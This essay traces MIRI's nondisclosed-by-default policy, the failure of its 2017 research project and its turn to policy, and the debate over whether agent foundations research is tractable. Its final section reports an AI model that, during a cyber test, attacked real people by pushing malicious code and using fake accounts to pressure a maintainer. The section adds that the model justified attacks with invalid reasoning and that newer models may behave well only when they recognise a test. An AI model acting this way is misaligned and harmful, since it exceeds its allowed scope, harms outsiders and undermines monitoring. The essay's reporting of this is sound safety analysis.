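MIRI called its new policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios (2018) described this as the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how openly to discuss potentially dangerous AI research.

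Soares's main fear was that a theory of how to aim optimizers would also help people build more powerful ones. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound. If a length squared is between 1.9 and 2.1, the length is between about 1.37 and 1.45. This protects engineers from rounding errors but does not make their computers faster. If MIRI's insights were like that, Soares thought, it should share them as widely as possible. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. An insight of that sort might speed up AI in ways that nobody could foresee at first, so Soares favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

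This argument is strongest if AGI is far away. Soares admitted that if deep learning was already close to producing it, MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect anyone's capabilities research. He also said that haste was essential. He could hold both views because he did not know when AGI would arrive. His colleagues disagreed about the timing, and he did not want a policy that would be safe only if AGI came soon.

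Soares also thought secrecy would help people think. He and some other researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to check. At closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would leave the room, they reported thinking more freely and having longer brainstorming sessions. A LessWrong commenter recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give somebody the idea. The evidence is only what researchers said about their own thinking, but this is a better argument for privacy than the fear of speeding up AI, because it holds even if the ideas are harmless. But it gives no reason to keep results private after researchers have checked them.

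Privacy would also save the time that researchers spent explaining themselves. Soares doubted that outsiders were missing much, since machine-learning engineers had no use for logical induction and people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He compared the current research to Faraday's journal, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell had turned it into a few equations. But Maxwell could do this because Faraday had let other people read his work. Under MIRI's policy, anyone who did the same for its research would probably have had to be on its staff.

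### The costs of privacy

Soares expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and assess researchers, raise money and get useful criticism. People elsewhere would also lose the benefit of MIRI's insights, although this worried him less. He planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment, but thought MIRI would probably have to accept most of the other drawbacks in full. Even so, he predicted the research would go significantly faster overall.

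Ben Pace, a LessWrong commenter, called the policy "a very bad strategy" for building a research field, but a sensible one for an organisation that wanted only to make progress itself. Donald Hobson was concerned about students who might join MIRI in five years. He said they could prepare by reading its work, and that even rough notes would be useful once MIRI was confident the notes were safe.

Another commenter was planning a dissertation on how to limit an AI's impact, and did not want to spend years rediscovering something MIRI already knew. Duplicated work has some value. A different reader noted that NASA sometimes has three teams write the same program independently, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But NASA then compares the programs, which nobody can do with research that one team keeps private.

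MIRI's experience in 2019 showed that by keeping research private, it was giving up the work and discussion that public research could prompt elsewhere. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a public paper by Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, dealt with the subsystem alignment problem from *Embedded Agency*. In its fundraising post that December, MIRI (2019) said it was "extremely happy" about the outside research and discussion the paper had prompted.

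Soares did not intend the rules to be rigid. His view in 2019 was that people should be able to publish without much bureaucracy if everyone on the project thought the work should obviously be public. Former staff have described the policy as less relaxed. A former researcher's account, which caused a long argument on LessWrong in 2021, described secrecy between colleagues as well as towards outsiders. One participant had the impression that many researchers found it easier to say nothing than to keep track of what they were allowed to say. The reply was that the policy had been compulsory. A member of a later team that worked with Soares wanted its project to become less private over time, because the team by then had actual research directions and needed feedback on them. These few recollections, from different periods, cannot show how much secrecy slowed the research, but they suggest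 that the loss of outside criticism mattered to some of the researchers.

### The project "largely failed"

MIRI grew quickly after the update. In 2017 it had set out to hire about ten researchers in two years, and it came close. Its research team reached 20 in February 2020. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019.

In December 2019, Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected but "steady", and that he felt a little less confused each week. The researchers sometimes found that three apparently unrelated problems needed the same tool, such as order theory, the mathematics of what comes before what. He was disappointed to have spent so much time on his own confusions instead of getting exciting results, but he thought they would come reasonably soon.

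In the 2020 strategy update by MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He could not tell whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the reason for stopping was that progress was slow, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the project, which Soares had not completely given up on. He was no more optimistic about other organisations' plans than before.

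Some readers thought this meant MIRI was abandoning agent foundations, but an employee explained that MIRI was scaling back only the research it had started in 2017.

A well-funded team that believed in the idea worked on it for more than three years and did not convince its own leaders that it was worth continuing. That is some evidence against the project, and it counts for more because Soares had every reason to want the project to succeed. The outcome also casts doubt on his way of measuring progress. He had felt less confused every week in 2019, but a year later he could not say which of three very different things had gone wrong. He may have become less confused, but the feeling was a poor guide to whether the project would work.

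Outsiders cannot tell whether the research failed because the theory was wrong or because the team carried it out badly. A wrong theory would count against MIRI's ideas, but if the team carried it out badly, someone else might succeed with the same approach. Critics who had seen the work might have been able to tell which it was. Nor can anyone check the prediction that privacy would speed up the research, because there was no open version of the project to compare it with. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the secrecy understandable but complained that in some areas nobody really knew what MIRI had tried or why it had succeeded or failed. The secrecy still kept other researchers from learning from the failure.

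Donors had the same difficulty years later. When MIRI (2025) asked for donations on that forum, one reader asked which past projects had succeeded, which had failed and how MIRI could tell. An employee, speaking personally, named agent foundations as a clear success and said a large "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This push may have been the last stage of the 2017 project or an attempt to rescue it. The employee denied that MIRI withheld full lists of its outputs and budgets for fear of speeding up AI, but could not offer an outsider much help in assessing future projects.

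### Public research and the turn to policy

MIRI kept some of its research public throughout. It named two pieces of work as its most interesting in 2020, but warned that its published work was not representative of its research overall.

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. A frame is essentially a table in which each row is a way the agent could be, each column is a way everything else could be, and each cell is the world that results. There are many ways to divide the same world into agent and surroundings, and Garrabrant studied how the resulting tables are related, for example when one agent is part of another.

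Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for reasoners in Emmy's position, whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one. Such a reasoner can use a set of probabilities instead of a single one and judge each action by its worst case. If it knows only that a coin comes up heads between 40 and 70 per cent of the time, it will value a ticket that pays a dollar on heads at 40 cents, and one that pays a dollar on tails at 30 cents. The two tickets together always pay a dollar, but their separate values add up to 70 cents, and the 30-cent difference reflects what the reasoner does not know about the coin.

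In 2018 Soares insisted that MIRI was not trying to influence or persuade anyone, because plenty of other people were already doing that. By early 2024 MIRI had reversed its priorities, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) listed public communication and policy as the institute's main concerns. MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI.

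Agent foundations research continued at MIRI after the newer project failed, but ended there with this change. MIRI parted ways with the team at the end of June 2024, after considering whether to change the team's focus or sponsor it as an independent group. Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had spent much of the first half of the year on the decision and then on looking for work.

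MIRI (2024) explained its decision to stop funding agent foundations research in a newsletter. One reader found the decision surprising, arguing that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time, so MIRI should want to support research on problems that people would still have to solve. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The employee was still glad that the research existed.

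By December 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team. MIRI (2025) only briefly mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research", and its research page now calls such work "a fairly small part" of what it does. All six new papers in MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), published in June, came from its governance team.

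## Whether foundational research was tractable

Outsiders had doubts about agent foundations before the rocket dialogue, and years before MIRI stopped funding the research. They questioned whether a theory of ideal agents would apply to the AI people actually build, and whether reasoning has a theory precise enough to build on. They also thought developers might learn what they needed from early failures instead.

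### Dewey's 10 per cent

Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI. In 2017 he had doubts about highly reliable agent design (HRAD), as MIRI and its critics called the core of agent foundations. He thought that if HRAD research reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, there was about a 20 per cent chance that it would significantly help the builders of the first advanced AI to align it. Allowing for other research, he lowered this to about 10 per cent.

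He accepted much of MIRI's argument. He also found AIXI unsatisfying, and thought people should be very worried if nobody could describe what an advanced system was doing. But he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The most he had heard in AIXI's favour was that two accomplished machine-learning researchers found it useful for inspiration. Engineers would also have to approximate any such theory to use it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

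Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent. Researchers use it to justify practical methods in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

He also gave an example of the kind of mistake he feared. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the beginning. A program that copies text until it reaches the zero can run past the memory set aside for it, and this is still a major source of security holes. Soares thought that AI developers could make early choices that seemed just as minor and later find their systems extremely hard to align. The example shows how long an early mistake can last, but it is weaker evidence that avoiding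 one takes a new theory, because storing the length was already a known alternative.

Other experts' opinions also influenced Dewey. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had collected opinions on five MIRI papers from seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers. It tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other technical work, though some reviewers found individual papers novel and impressive.

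MIRI was outside academia and wrote unlike academics, so Dewey considered whether reviewers had failed to appreciate its work. He believed this had happened with MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a significant advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had persuaded him of its value, and he had no similar support for HRAD as a contribution to AI. AI researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify a system's goals and keep it open to correction. That makes it less likely that they were ignoring HRAD because it came from MIRI.

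Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people would endorse, and a system could check with them in unfamiliar situations. He borrowed an argument from Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, that such a system would not need a perfect understanding of human values. Even a vague understanding would be enough to predict that its user would not approve of being killed. Dewey was about 75 per cent confident that research like this was more promising than HRAD. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because far fewer people had tried to find fault with it.

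Dewey thought HRAD was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI arrived soon, because such AI would resemble the machine learning of the time. He has been right so far about the kind of AI people would build, since the leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from human writing and from feedback on their answers.

### Four cases for the research

People disagreed partly about what the research was supposed to produce. Rice and Manheim (2022) separated four arguments for the research that people had been confusing with one another, in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*.

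| Case | What the research would provide | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge about AI safety, with no claim to be the top priority | Wei Dai, on decision theory |
| Deconfusion | Less confusion about agents, with or without a finished theory | Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up | Demski, who thought it possible |
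| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly what any AI will do | John Wentworth, an independent researcher |

The last two cases, precise specification and prediction, are easy to confuse. Let P(x) mean "we can understand and predict satisfactorily how the AI system x will act". Precise specification requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one advanced system (∃x P(x)), while prediction requires P(x) to be true for every system (∀x P(x)), including those that nobody designed to be understood.

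A reader of the forum post behind the paper thought prediction was too ambitious because of Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem does not rule out predicting the behaviour of programs of a particular design. Wentworth also meant prediction less literally, and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict things about matter that they could never work out in practice from quantum mechanics.

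Rice and Manheim could not tell whether Dewey was arguing against precise specification or prediction. Either way, his complaint about complete axioms is weaker against deconfusion, the case MIRI's staff usually made, because people can become less confused without finding any axioms. But research on real neural networks or in cognitive psychology might clear up some of the same questions, so the case for foundational research also depends on how it compares with those alternatives.

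### Momentum and fitness

In September 2018, a few weeks before the rocket dialogue appeared, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published an essay on an assumption he thought lay behind MIRI's research. He called the assumption "realism about rationality". The label caught on, but people still disagree about what it covers, which is why a wiki page on the dispute is titled *Something like realism about rationality*.

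Ngo contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact definition, mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is essential to biology, but no biologist can look at an organism and write down a simple equation for its fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality, in Ngo's sense, thinks intelligence is more like momentum. Such a person would find it natural to believe that there is one ideal decision theory, or that a given body of evidence justifies exactly one degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.

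Ngo meant to describe his disagreement more than to prove his position. His main reason for doubt was that intelligence looks messy in people, animals and neural networks. But he accepted that human intelligence works in many areas it did not evolve for, which is some evidence for a simple principle behind it.

One commenter imagined two groups studying the planets centuries ago. One says that planets must move in circles because the circle is the simplest shape, and the other says that nature is too complicated for exact rules. The first group is wrong, but its successors will find the right answer, while the second has no reason to keep looking. Ngo replied that the planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically. If the groups were studying what makes people happy or what makes start-ups succeed, the second could make progress by experiment, while the first might spend years on elegant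 equations with unjustified assumptions. Both examples are sound, so the dispute is over whether intelligence is more like planetary motion or more like happiness and start-up success.

### How much an imprecise theory can support

Demski disagreed with Ngo's essay in 2020, saying that his own view, and that of people around MIRI, was closer to "rationality is like fitness". Biologists cannot write down an organism's fitness, but they still need the theory of evolution. He thought AI researchers needed a similar theory for agents, and that its exact status mattered much less than Ngo supposed.

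Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, cited the rocket dialogue among other MIRI writing and said MIRI seemed unusually confident of three things: that people could learn more about ideal agents, that this would help them build AI they understood better, and that it would happen in time to affect real systems. He agreed with the first, partly agreed with the second and rejected the third. Yudkowsky had compared alignment to rocketry, which depended on exact physics, but Shah struggled to name anything comparable that people had built from a better understanding of evolutionary fitness.

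Shah explained the difference with an example from programming. Someone who adds two numbers in Python can rely on the answer without thinking about the machine code underneath. In C, the programmer has to remember that the sum may be too large for the space reserved for it. People can build many layers of technology on an idea only if they can safely forget what is underneath, and he thought this required extremely accurate predictions. A less precise theory supports one further layer, as when someone who understands evolution works out that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective. But MIRI's theory would have to change machine learning, which would then have to produce a safe AGI, and he thought this was one more layer than the theory could support.

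Extra layers are a problem because their risks of failure compound. If a design relies on ten independent properties and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. One participant pointed out that engineers can plan for some failures, as they do when they design computers to keep working after a few transistors break. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would have error margins narrow enough to plan around, and said that theories of why deep learning works on new data mostly did not.

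Demski replied that fitness does support further theory, such as kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also argued that confidence in computer security comes from an argument that relies on very few assumptions, each very likely to be true, rather than from predicting exactly what attackers will do. If a valid argument needs three assumptions and each is 99 per cent likely, its conclusion is at least 97 per cent likely, even if the assumptions are related. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system people build, and that an imprecise theory would make it hard to be confident in them. Shah's answer seems right. Demski's comparison describes the sort of argument that would be good enough, but his side still needs one that applies to a trained neural network.

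Demski and the critics disagreed less about timing than it first appeared. He too was pessimistic that the theory would arrive soon enough to matter, but he worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about what would happen without it. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but in reasoning this way he conceded much of what critics had said about tractability.

Ngo restated his objection in the same discussion. He now thought that the best way to find out what intelligence is would be to study how it works in practice, whereas MIRI mostly studied perfect rationality, an extreme case that might not make sense. He pointed out that "perfect fitness" doesn't make sense even to someone who understands evolution. Demski said that MIRI had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from earlier theorists and was trying to make it more realistic. He thought logical induction was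 important because it described a reasoner with limits. *Embedded Agency* fits Demski's description, though logical induction still needs enormous computing power.

### The 2025 debate about experiments

Seven years after Ngo's essay, people were still arguing about how to tell whether the theory was right. Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) described his research as falling between mathematics and science. He was trying to understand something in the real world, while mathematicians can study whatever they like. Unlike most scientists, he worked almost entirely with mathematics and found it hard even to think of a relevant experiment. His model was Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a modern computer.

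A critic of the post, who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety, argued that most elegant mathematics never describes anything in the world, and that people remember the exceptions because they make good stories. In the critic's view, only experiments can pick out the useful theories. Altair had said that he could not experiment on powerful agents because they did not exist yet, but the critic pointed to people and to existing AI models, which anyone can test cheaply. The critic saw no reason to trust a theory of agents about AGI if it explained nothing about either.

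A defender of Altair's approach listed ideas that began with abstract thought, including Galileo's work on motion, Einstein's on relativity and Turing's machines. The critic replied that scientists kept those ideas because they later passed tests. Two other readers doubted Altair's account of Turing, who had been trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, not to build better computers. The example still has some force, because the theory came first and turned out to be useful, but Turing's success is then weak evidence about people who set out to find a theory for a practical purpose.

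Altair said that he checked his assumptions against reality and wanted a theory that could make testable predictions about current systems. After more than three years, he did not yet have one to test, and he would not be surprised if it took a few more. He speaks only for himself, but his reply shows how hard it is to judge the research from outside. Another researcher, Cole Wyeth, offered a prediction. He had expected language models to be fairly good at imitating Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction inside AIXI, without any special training, and an experiment apparently confirmed this. Dewey had thought in 2017 that describing neural networks in such terms might not help anyone understand them. Wyeth's result is the sort of evidence that critics had asked for, although he called the connection "very loose" and it concerns how models predict, not their goals.

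That autumn, Ngo commented in the same discussion that he had changed his position "dramatically" and now held something very close to the realism about rationality that he had once criticised, though he would have to reread his essay to be sure how close. He even thought that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. Ngo had been the best-known critic of the assumption, so his reversal is a reason to reconsider it. But he did not explain in the comment why he had changed his mind, and he did not say that the theory would be ready in time, which Shah had doubted most.

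### Learning from early failures

Developers might not need a theory in advance if AI systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, as Dewey expected them to. He thought that if people's ignorance exposed them to many unforeseen problems, some would probably appear in weaker systems, where researchers who cared about alignment would notice them. He made an exception for "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

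Shah was more optimistic. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019, he gave a very rough 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those most worried about the long-term future made no extra effort. He expected researchers to learn from lesser failures, just as they had begun to study fairness after noticing that some AI systems were biased. He thought an AI would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause their extinction, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people. He knew that others expected developers to patch the visible problem and carry on.

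MIRI mainly doubted that developers could fix early failures, even if they noticed them. In his 2017 reply to Dewey, Soares said that a serious flaw would most likely stop a system from working or make it obviously misaligned, but he worried that a team might not be able to work out how to fix the misalignment in a reasonable time. He thought it would be particularly hard to improvise a way of directing a system's reasoning late in development. Soares and Dewey both expected warnings, but they disagreed about how much a warning would help people who lacked a theory of what had gone wrong.

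Shah later conceded that his own strategy would look worse if people had to get everything right before a sudden jump in AI's abilities, because they could gather less evidence first. He was still not convinced that MIRI's strategy would work.

A failure in July 2026 tested both expectations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring the hacking skills of AI agents when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had deliberately given the model internet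 access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. AISI (2026) found that the incident caused no real-world harm.

This is close to what Dewey and Shah had expected. A system deceived people well before it could do anything catastrophic, and its testers noticed, published what had happened and investigated. AISI also improved its monitoring and the barriers around its tests. Those changes make another incident less likely to hurt anyone but do not change what a model will try to do.

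The investigation was less reassuring about how well people understood the model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. Dewey had hoped that people could trust a system's decisions if they approved of the reasoning behind them. That is harder if a model can use bad arguments to convince itself to attack, and Järviniemi and colleagues warned that such arguments could make monitoring more difficult.

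MIRI's supporters could reasonably call this an example of building a powerful system without knowing how to describe what it believes or wants. But agent foundations did not supply the explanation either. Researchers gained what understanding they had by experimenting on the model itself, which is how critics of agent foundations had expected progress to happen.

Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation is better training, which would mean that developers are learning from failures, as Dewey and Shah had hoped. The other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested, which would make their good behaviour much weaker evidence of how they would act elsewhere.
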